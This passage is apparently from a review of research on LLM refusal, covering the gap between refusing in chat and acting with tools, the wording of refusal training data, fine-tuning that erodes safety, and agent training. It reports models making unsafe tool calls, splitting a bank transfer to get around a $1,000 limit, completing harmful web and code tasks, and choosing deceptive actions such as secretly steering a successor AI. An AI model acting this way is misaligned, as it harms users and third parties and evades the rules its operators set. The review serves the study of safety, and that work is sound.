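| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe call with ordinary wording | Of those, unsafe call under pressure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
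| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice as large. Command R's gap was small partly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called a tool on 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

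Safety reminders in the system prompt narrowed the gap in all five models. With ordinary wording, it fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. This design can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of how the request is phrased. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other versions ask for specific ones by name, so some of the gap may come from the models following an explicit instruction to call a tool.

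In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these influences by moving from chat to tool use in steps. They ran AgentHarm's harmful tasks on eight open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. Telling a model that it was an autonomous assistant, without giving it any tools, barely changed how often it refused. They then made the tools visible but told the model to reply in prose, and finally told it to carry out the task with the tools. In these last two conditions, they counted any response that did not call the harmful tool as a refusal.

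Refusal fell in every model between plain chat and the final step, when the model was told to act, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the tasks in chat, 39.5% with tools visible and 9.6% when told to act. Gemma 4 12B refused 93.5% in chat and still refused 78.0% at the final step. Making the tools visible accounted for 35 to 88% of the total drop, or 23 to 62% when the researchers also removed a system prompt line that told the model to issue tool calls. An explicit order to act can't explain this part of the drop, because the models were told to answer in prose at that step.

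The chat refusal rates in this experiment are probably too high, though, because AgentHarm's tasks ask for actions that a model without tools cannot take. Rodríguez and colleagues tried to exclude replies in which the model said only that it lacked the means, but their breakdown of refusals by stated reason implies that they still counted 23 to 61% of the chat replies to harmless tasks as refusals. For Llama 3.1 8B, 65% of the chat replies to harmful tasks were refusals that gave no reason. If some of those were due to the missing tools, the true fall in refusal is smaller than 84 points.

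A model can also state a rule in chat but break it with a tool while handling a legitimate request, which is a different failure from acting on a harmful one. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B on bank transfers, with a limit of $1,000 each and a ban on splitting larger sums. In the paper's example, the model declined a $2,000 transfer in chat, citing the limit, but made two payments of $1,000 when it had a transfer tool. Over 1,500 runs in all, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules in chat, but with tools it broke them or tried to on 63% of plain requests and 85% of those that described the transfer as an internal correction. With tools, Mistral followed the rules on plain requests but broke them or tried to on 76% of those described as corrections. The abstract reports perfect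 compliance in chat for both models, but the results section reports violations by Mistral in 2 to 18% of replies for three kinds of prompt.

### Training on written refusals alone

Nawal and colleagues tested whether refusal training without tools affects tool calls. They trained each of their seven models further on 160 examples, none of which contained a tool. Half of the examples paired a harmful behaviour with one of eight short written refusals, and none of these behaviours were among the 296 used for testing. The other half paired harmless instructions with ordinary answers. They used the same training settings and a single random seed for all seven models.

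| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | Calls on harmful requests, after | Calls on summary requests, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

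In Llama 3.1 8B, Hermes 3 and Mistral Nemo, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 points, while the models kept opening pages to summarise them. Training on written refusals can therefore change how a model uses a tool that never appeared in the training examples. Llama 3.2 3B also made fewer harmful calls, but it made about a fifth fewer harmless ones too. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool, and Qwen2.5 produced strings of repeated tool-call tokens, so the results for these three models are not evidence about refusal.

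The drops in the three successful runs are far larger than the changes of a few points in refusal rates when Chang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models were trained with a different seed. But the training recipe is unstable, since it broke three of the seven models, and another seed might give quite different numbers. The researchers did not report a version trained on the 80 harmless examples alone, which would show how much of the drop came from the refusals. After this training, they also counted only calls, not harmful answers. A model can make very few calls and still answer most harmful requests, as Mistral 7B did in the main test.

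### Why a refusal might not carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that the cause lies in the training data. Human raters and reward models mostly judge written answers, so safety training may change how a model produces text but only weakly affect its choice of tools. The training test on Llama, Hermes and Mistral Nemo rules out the strongest version of this hypothesis, in which training on refusals without tools would leave tool calls unchanged. A weaker version remains possible, because after training those models still made the call on 28 to 51% of the harmful requests.

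The evidence Cartagena and Teixeira cite doesn't support one of their arguments for the hypothesis. They claim that safety instructions in the system prompt affect a model's text more readily than its tool calls, because models attempted forbidden calls equally often whether or not software blocked them. That comparison tests the effect of blocking, not of instructions. The safety instructions raised the share of runs without a forbidden call in all six models, by 15 to 42 percentage points.

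A proper test would train the same model on refusals with and without tools and compare the results. Safety data with tools exist. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), for example, describes training agents on pairs of complete records of the same task, with an LLM judge picking the safer record in each pair. Nawal and colleagues recommend comparing equal amounts of training on written refusals, on the decision whether to call a tool, and on both.

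To look for the cause, Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along its refusal direction just before it began to respond. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker with tools than in chat. A weaker signal also predicted an unsafe tool call. Given one run with an unsafe call and one without, the signal was lower in the unsafe run 76 to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

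A weaker refusal signal may contribute to the gap between refusing in chat and refusing to act in some models, but it can't be a general explanation. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 13 to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, though it prevented 90% in Gemma. These reductions came mostly from the models no longer calling tools, not from calling them more safely. Gemma's result is also hard to interpret, because removing this direction in chat made the model refuse more often, whereas removing a refusal signal should make it refuse less. The same happened in Qwen. In Llama 3.1 70B, the signal did not weaken significantly with tools, yet the model still made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it had refused in chat.

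Nawal and colleagues got similarly mixed results in a related experiment. They shifted each model's activations along a direction derived from written refusals and compared the call rate with the rate under shifts in random directions. The difference ranged from 71 points lower in Mistral Nemo to 12 points higher in Qwen2.5. Calls fell in three models, the same three in which refusal training had worked cleanly. This is consistent with written refusal and tool use being closely linked in some models and barely linked in others, but three models are too few to establish it.

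Rodríguez and colleagues propose instead that the models recognise harm about as well with tools as in chat, but refuse only when they detect more of it. They scored the tool prompts along the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat. A harmful request scored higher than a harmless one 76 to 91% of the time. They then compared requests with the same score in the two settings. In all eight models, the score at which the model refused half the time was higher with tools. Refusal rates differed most among the lowest-scoring requests, where they were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools.

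This evidence fits a higher threshold for refusing, but it has two weaknesses. First, in five of the models, the estimated chat threshold lay below the reading of every harmful request in the set, so the data don't show where it is. Second, the inflated chat refusals would make the chat threshold look very low, because a model that declines a task for lack of tools will do so whether the task is mildly or severely harmful.

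The threshold account also raises doubts about what Gupta and colleagues' weaker signal means. In Rodríguez and colleagues' models, harm readings were also usually lower with tools, but the shift was no larger than the shift along a typical random direction. Adding tools changes the prompt a great deal and moves the activations in many directions at once, so a drop along one of them may have little to do with refusal in particular.

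None of these experiments shows which part of the developers' original training data caused the gap. Gupta and colleagues tested finished models, as did Rodríguez and colleagues, who say they cannot tell whether the gap comes from pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training or training with tools. Nawal and colleagues did train models, but they started with ones the developers had already trained.

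Hermes 3 builds on Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between it and Meta's own version must come from post-training. In the same study, Hermes called the tool on 84.5% of the harmful requests and wrote a refusal alongside 44.0% of those calls. Meta's version called the tool on 70.3% of the requests and wrote a refusal alongside 11.5% of those calls. Post-training can therefore change both how often a model acts on a harmful request and how often it refuses in words while acting. But the two developers' post-training differed in far more than the refusal examples, so the comparison can't show whether those examples, the tool-use records or something else caused the differences.

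## Experiments that vary the refusal examples

Training copies of one base model on different safety data shows the effect of the refusal examples more clearly than comparing finished models does. Researchers have varied the prompts, the wording of the refusals and the training method. Most of these experiments measure written refusal, which carries over only partly to tool calls.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

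Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) ran such experiments in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, using WildJailbreak, a dataset they had built. They started with the base version of Llama 2 7B and the instruction data for Tülu 2, the predecessor of Tülu 3. They used a keyword filter to remove the examples with refusals, because some of these declined at first and then complied. They then added up to 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak to the remaining 300,000.

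WildJailbreak has four kinds of prompt. Each prompt is either direct, meaning plainly worded, or disguised, meaning worded as if to get around safeguards. Both types can be harmful or harmless, and the dataset pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless ones with answers. One direct harmless prompt is a question about how to eliminate the risk of bacteria when preparing raw sushi.

The table gives percentages for one model per mixture. Jiang and colleagues made new disguised prompts for testing, using the same method as for the training prompts.

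| Safety data added | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Harmful compliance, disguised prompts | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, disguised prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four kinds | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Harmful only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Direct only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Direct harmful only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Disguised only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
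| Disguised harmful only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

The model trained on harmful prompts alone complied with only 0.2% of disguised harmful requests, but it also refused 54.4% of disguised harmless ones. Every disguised prompt in its safety data was paired with a refusal, so refusing anything that looked disguised fitted those data perfectly. Adding harmless disguised prompts with ordinary answers made that rule fail during training. Over-refusal then dropped to 1.6%, while harmful compliance rose only to 1.7%.

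The contrasting prompts made little difference on XSTest's plainly worded questions. The lowest and highest over-refusal rates differed by 4 percentage points (10 of 250 questions), which could be chance. The 300,000 ordinary examples may already have taught the model to answer such questions.

The harmless prompts also seem to have improved refusal of harmful requests that did not resemble the training data. Each of the three harmful-only mixtures did worse than its counterpart with harmless prompts on HarmBench, ToxiGen (a test for hateful text about social groups) and a collection of disguised prompts written by users. On the user-written prompts, harmful compliance was 36.7% with harmful examples alone and 14.0% with all four kinds of example. A model that had only learned to recognise WildJailbreak's style of disguise would probably do worse on other people's. On XSTest's harmful questions,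 however, the harmful-only models refused 2 to 7 percentage points more.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data, using half the ordinary examples to save computing time. Adding 2,000 safety examples already helped considerably. It took up to 60,000 to score above 95% on a measure that averages the rates of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

Adding safety data did not always help, however. A model trained on older public safety datasets instead of WildJailbreak complied with 66.0% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 59.1% for the model trained without safety data. The researchers suspect the cause was using the preferred responses from preference pairs as SFT examples, since the better of two responses can still be a poor one to imitate.

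### The wording of a refusal

Most refusals in safety datasets combine a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what each part teaches. They trained base versions of four models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts with refusals. The harmful prompts stayed the same, while another language model rewrote the refusals to keep only the statement, only the reason, or both. In a further version, the reason named the requested act, for example "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal".

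The table shows the percentage of harmless look-alike requests that each model refused. The requests come from XSTest and a similar set called OKTest.

| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Statement, then reason | 60 | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Statement only | 54 | 45 | 46 | 58 |
| Reason only | 35 | 24 | 32 | 29 |
| Reason only, naming the act | 25 | 16 | 27 | 24 |

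Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon when its training data included the refusal statement. Trained on the reasons alone, it gave instructions for the balloon but still withheld help with blowing up a house. It replied that this was illegal and dangerous, without saying that it was refusing. A scorer that matches stock refusal phrases would not count that reply as a refusal.

Dropping the statement had little effect on safety. On two sets of openly harmful requests, the reason-only models complied with 0 to 6%, compared with 0 to 3% for models trained on both parts. On four harder benchmarks, many of whose prompts are disguised, Llama's average compliance rate was 20% with reasons only and 21% with both parts. Naming the act in the reason may make models slightly less safe. Models trained on such reasons complied with 2 to 8% of the openly harmful requests, a higher rate than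 the statement-and-reason models in all eight comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as a second judge, the rates were 0 to 5% and 0 to 2%, respectively. The models whose reasons named the act refused the fewest harmless requests, but Kim and Kim did not test them on the four harder benchmarks.

A predictable opening seems to cause much of the over-refusal, even when the opening has nothing to do with refusing. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before each reason, Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 35% to 55%. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of the usual ones lowered the rate from 60% to 45%, and moving the statement to the end of the response lowered it to 44%. Reasons cut to one sentence still led to far fewer false refusals than refusal statements of about the same length, so length does not explain the results.

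A likely explanation is that a stock opening teaches the model to start its reply to every harmful prompt the same way, and one alarming word is often enough to predict when to do so, whereas a reason has to begin with something about the particular request. To check this, Kim and Kim blanked out the words of 79 harmless XSTest questions one at a time to see which words most affected the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply. For Llama trained on both the stock opening and the reason, these were mainly risky-sounding words in 48 of the questions, compared with none for Llama trained on reasons alone.

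Another test began refusals with the statement only when the training prompt contained a chosen word. With "shoot", about 51 of the 256 refusals began with the statement. Compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, but it stayed at 88 to 90% when a different word was chosen. The result for "money" is much weaker. Compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when the chosen word was any of the other four. Each word had 50 questions, so the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

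The same ordering held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and for up to 2,048 safety examples. The best of these models still refused 17% of the safe XSTest questions, about twice the rate in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gap comes from stricter scoring, because Kim and Kim counted partial refusals and evasive answers as refusals. They also trained on far less data, with no harmless look-alikes. Neither group tested look-alikes and reason-only refusals together.

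### Imitation, written reasoning and preference pairs

Another way to include reasons is to have the model write them before it decides. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared this with plain SFT and with preference training, starting from the base versions of three models. For plain SFT, they used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. The reasoning version used the same prompts, but each response began with reasoning about whether the request was safe.

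For preference training, they used odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT and a preference term in one loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log P(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}
$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of response $y$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses. The first term is the SFT loss on the preferred response. The second term shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and its weight, $\lambda$, is 0.1 here. If $P$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.2 for the rejected one, the first term is 0.69. The odds are 1 and 0.25, so the second term is $-0.1 \times \log 0.8$, or 0.02. Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model to keep the new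 model near its starting point.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with in WildJailbreak and in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, most of which are disguised. The last column gives the percentage of safe XSTest questions each model refused.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
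| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Written reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and also lowered harmful compliance on StrongREJECT. This fits Kim and Kim's finding that reasons tied to the request help a model tell harmless requests from harmful ones. The reasons have to be in the training data, though. When Kim and Kim asked their finished models to think step by step, those trained with refusal statements still over-refused far more than the others. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, reasoning helped by more than the statistical uncertainty only in Gemma.

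ORPO gave the lowest harmful compliance, but it isn't clear how much of this is due to the method. ORPO needs a rejected response for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts matched to BeaverTails, although they describe their comparison as holding the training data fixed. The ORPO set probably had a much larger share of safety examples. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also found ORPO the least vulnerable of six fine-tuning methods, with SFT and DPO the most vulnerable. But its ORPO pairs contrasted safe with unsafe responses, while SFT had no explicit safety signal. Neither experiment separates the effect of the loss function from that of the safety information in the data.

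Loss of ability could also explain some of the low harmful compliance. On 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%, the ORPO version of Llama scored 28.5% and the SFT version scored 35.5%. The classifier Llama Guard 3 judged whether responses to harmful requests were unsafe, and it would label an answer safe if it was too muddled to be useful.

The over-refusal figures come from matching stock refusal phrases, and they vary between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the ORPO version of Gemma twice with the same settings, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in the first run but answered those 18 in the second. Differences of a few points in the table therefore mean little, but the differences between SFT and SFT with reasoning are much larger.

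### Similar behaviour from different internals

The three methods also changed how the models represent refusal, but these changes did not consistently match the changes in behaviour. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. Yet Gemma complied with 44.2% of the WildJailbreak requests after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. In Qwen, SFT with and without reasoning led to nearly the same compliance on those requests, although the two refusal directions differed throughout the network.

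After SFT or ORPO, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in Llama and Qwen peaked in the middle-to-late layers, but after training with reasoning, it rose gradually across the layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates a distinct kind of refusal. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a model that reasons first has less need to settle on a refusal before it starts generating text.

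The researchers also replaced activations from harmful prompts with those from harmless ones to find which components affected refusal. In Llama after SFT, the largest effect came from an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After training with reasoning, it came from an MLP block, which processes each token separately. In Qwen, MLP blocks had the largest effect whatever the training method, so the base model also influences where refusal develops.

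As a result, some models were easier to correct afterwards. Pushing Gemma's activations towards refusal in the layers where the refusal signal was strongest cut harmful compliance by 18.8 points in the version trained with reasoning and by 8 points in the SFT version. A similar intervention on Llama reduced its MMLU score to between 0 and 4%, depending on the training method.

### Scale's results on Nemotron

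Commercial developers combine several of these methods and seldom publish separate results for each. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports some results by stage for safety training on NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 models. For the Lightning model, Scale AI began with SFT on its own set of dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. It then used open-weight models to generate more tasks and reasoning examples, and continued with DPO.

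Scale tested the result on FORTRESS, its benchmark of 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. With written reasoning on, SFT lowered the model's risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages lowered it to 15.3, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, or about 22 more of the 500. With written reasoning off, the full training lowered the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which is still higher than the original model's 25.8 with reasoning on.

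Scale also used RL on a second model, Bolt, to reduce profiling, such as sorting job candidates by their guessed national origin. Scale wrote 260 profiling requests and paired each with a lawful version, the same task without the profiling. Bolt declined 8% of the profiling requests before training and 59% after, and it completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both times. It declined 54% of the profiling requests in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas missing from the training data. Scale also found that Bolt refused slightly more often on one over-refusal benchmark and left slightly more questions unanswered on a bias benchmark.

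Like the WildJailbreak experiments, these results show that training can raise refusals of harmful requests without much loss of compliance with closely matched harmless ones. But Scale AI built the SFT data, FORTRESS and the profiling test, and has a commercial interest in showing that its training works. The paired prompts in the profiling test also differ by design only in the profiling instruction, which makes the lawful ones easier to recognise than many borderline requests in real use. An independent test on other prompts would show how far the gains extend.

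### Effects beyond refusal

Refusal examples teach a model to decline requests from people who want to do harm. A model could also cause harm that nobody asked for, for instance by deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) provides some evidence on whether ordinary safety data also reduces these tendencies.

Four models of 6.9 billion parameters were pretrained on data that differed only in how much text about AI it contained and in whether the AI in that text behaved well. All four then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data based on Olmo 3's. About 150,000 of the 2.15 million SFT conversations and 26,000 of the 270,000 preference pairs were safety examples, taken from WildJailbreak and two similar datasets.

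Each test question offered two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The prompts used before and after post-training differed slightly, but both told the model that it was an AI.

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
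|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% |

Post-training barely changed the rate of misaligned choices in the model pretrained on ordinary text, although the drop was larger, to 34.9%, when the model was not told that it was an AI assistant. In the model trained on extra documents about aligned AI, misaligned choices became slightly more common. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data, which target misuse, such as toxic content and dangerous instructions, rather than deception or power-seeking by the model itself.

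The large drop in the model trained on text about misaligned AI shows that the same post-training can have very different effects depending on the earlier training data. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in later training, but they did not test this.

They also did not train a version without the safety examples, so the scores reflect post-training as a whole. The small rise could come from the other two million conversations, or from chance, since they had the resources for only one run of each model. The results do show that a substantial set of refusal examples did not by itself ensure good choices on these questions. The models only picked between two written options, so it is unknown whether the examples would affect the same choices in an agent with tools.

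## Experiments that train on harmless tasks and agent demonstrations

Most post-training examples are harmless and unrelated to safety, but training on them can still change what a model refuses. Researchers found this first in chat models and later in agents, although in one experiment with agents, safe behaviour mostly survived further training.

### Harmless data in chat models

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses before and after one pass of further training on ordinary instruction data. The test used 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions with answers, raised the share of responses that scored 5 from 0.3%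 to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar set, the share rose from 0.6% to 12.1%, and with a set of questions about images it rose from 0% to 18.8%. For the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on Alpaca.

Higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes generally led to more harmful answers. Adding refusals to the training data helped only partly. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers was 31.8% with no safety examples mixed in, 21.8% with 250, and 22.1% with 1,000.

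Some harmless examples weaken refusal much more than others, as He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found in *What is in Your Safe Data?* They removed harmful content and refusals from Alpaca, then ranked the remaining examples by how closely they resembled harmful ones inside the model. The same Llama 2 model gave fully harmful answers to 13.0% of 520 harmful requests after training on 100 random examples, and to 71.0% after training on the 100 highest-ranked examples. The second figure is slightly higher than the 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples.

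Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or mathematics. When the researchers rewrote the responses in the random examples as lists, without changing their content, the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. The rate also varied widely by chance. Training on 100 random problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, produced an average rate of 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points across five seeds.

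The ranking might also help developers avoid the damage. After training on the lowest-ranked GSM8K problems, the model gave harmful answers to 19.4% of requests and scored 19.2% in mathematics, close to the 21.0% it reached with random problems. But the original model already scored 18.4%, so it learned little from any of these small sets. It is unclear whether the safer examples would work as well in training that substantially improves a model.

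Later models show the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, though less than training on harmful data did. The training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes: the model might forget its earlier safety training, or learning to be more helpful might conflict directly with refusing. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on harmless data leaves a model's internal perception of harm intact but makes the model more compliant in general. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness signal hardly changed in models trained to accept harmful instructions.

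### Agents trained on demonstrations

Developers often train agents on demonstrations, which are step-by-step records of ordinary tasks. The records seldom include a harmful request, so they rarely show an agent declining one. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested how such data affect safety. They used SFT to make two agents from each of three released chat models (Llama 3.1 8B, GLM-4 9B and Qwen2.5 7B), one for the web and one for writing and running code.

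To measure ordinary ability, the researchers gave the web agents 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, such as searching a forum or planning a route. They gave the code agents 124 household chores in a text simulation, such as cooling a lettuce and putting it on a countertop. To measure safety, they tested the code agents on 2,085 tasks from RedCode-Exec. For the web agents they built WebDojo, a set of simulated websites with harmful tasks such as buying illegal goods, posting abuse and uploading illegal files. They used 63 of these tasks in the evaluation, each requiring at most four steps.

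After training on web demonstrations, Llama completed 22.4% of the ordinary web tasks, up from 2.4%. It completed 61.9% of the harmful tasks, up from 23.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.7% to 7.9%. The table gives all six comparisons as percentages before and after training. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how often an agent completed the harmful tasks it did not refuse.

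| Model and domain | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed, of those not refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.7 → 7.9 | 35 → 67 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 28 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 | 15 → 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 | 51 → 68 |
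| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 | 73 → 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 | 62 → 89 |

Harmful completion rose in all six comparisons. Refusal fell in only four, although Hahm and colleagues also describe lower refusal as a consistent result. In the other two, both on web tasks, refusal rose from 2 to 3 of the 63 tasks for GLM and from 2 to 8 for Qwen.

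Two closed models also completed more harmful tasks after the researchers trained them on code demonstrations. Gemini 2.0 Flash's completion rate on these tasks rose from 50.2% to 77.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 19.9% to 3.2%. GPT-4o mini's completion rate rose from 30.1% to 42.0%, but its refusal rate fell only slightly, from 40.1% to 37.0%.

### Lost refusal and gained competence

An agent may complete more harmful tasks because it refuses fewer, because it uses its tools better, or both. Better tool use explains the whole increase for Qwen on the web. Like the invented agent F described earlier, the original model had few safeguards to lose. It refused only 2 of the 63 harmful tasks, completed 9 and failed at the other 52. After training, it refused 8, completed 36 and failed at 19.

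GLM's code agent shows the opposite pattern. It completed about 73% of the harmful tasks it did not refuse, both before and after training. Its overall completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 9 percentage points because it had nearly stopped refusing. Its success on the household chores more than tripled, but this apparently did not make it better at running damaging code.

After training, Llama completed 39 of the 63 web tasks, up from 15, because it refused fewer tasks and succeeded more often at the rest. If refusals had fallen from 20 to 5 but its success rate on the remaining tasks had not changed, it would have completed about 20. It would have completed about 29 if it had still refused 20 tasks but succeeded at 67% of the rest, as it did after training. On these figures, the higher success rate contributed more than the drop in refusals, although the two reinforced each other. This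 assumes that the tasks Llama refused were about as difficult as the others, which may be wrong.

Harmless tasks on the same websites would give a better measure of competence. WebDojo has 70 of them, with instructions similar to the harmful ones, such as buying bananas instead of cocaine. Hahm and colleagues report that the trained agents completed 69 to 76% of a subset of these tasks and 53 to 63% of the harmful ones. They do not report the original models' scores on the harmless tasks, which would show how much of the rise in harmful completion to expect from improved skill alone.

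Refusals on web tasks may be undercounted because the researchers used a script that looked for certain patterns, such as a response opening with "I can't", and could miss refusals worded differently. The system prompt for these tasks also told agents to try their best not to reject the user's demands. The original models and the trained agents received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the changes. But it may explain why GLM and Qwen refused so little before training, and training may have made Llama follow it more closely.

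The paper also gives conflicting figures for the trained Llama agents. In the main comparison, the web agent completed 61.9% of the harmful tasks and refused 7.9%. In a later experiment, apparently the same agent completed 76.2% and refused none. The code agent's success rate on household chores is 71.8% in one place and 84.3% in the other. No number of successes out of 124 tasks gives 84.3%, but 113 out of the full set of 134 does. The ten extra tasks can't explain the gap, because succeeding at all of them would have raised the first result only to 73.9%.

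Completion of harmful web tasks rose by 38 points on one set of figures and 52 on the other, so these differences don't affect the main finding. However, they affect the claim that code training made Llama more capable, because its success on household chores did not change on the main figures. Hahm and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so differences of a few tasks may be due to chance.

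### How the first words affect refusal

He and colleagues conjectured that harmless lists weaken refusal by changing how a response begins, for example from an apology to the first item of a list. Hahm and colleagues give a similar explanation for agents. Because each token of a response depends on the ones before it, an opening such as "I cannot" makes a refusal likely, while an opening that names a button to click makes an action likely. If $x$ is a task and $o$ is a possible opening, the chance of refusal is:

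$$
P(\text{refuse}\mid x) = \sum_{o} P(o\mid x)\,P(\text{refuse}\mid x, o)
$$

Suppose a model opens with "I cannot" 60% of the time and with an action otherwise. It refuses 98% of the time after the first opening and 2% of the time after the second, so its overall refusal rate is 59.6%. Training on demonstrations where every response begins with an action might reduce the chance of opening with "I cannot" to 5%. The overall refusal rate would then drop to 6.8%, even though the refusal rate after each opening hasn't changed.

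The change can be more abrupt when the model always picks the most probable next token, as in Hahm and colleagues' tests, because a moderate shift in probability can then turn consistent refusal into compliance. With tokens selected this way, the invented model would open with "I cannot" every time before training and never afterwards.

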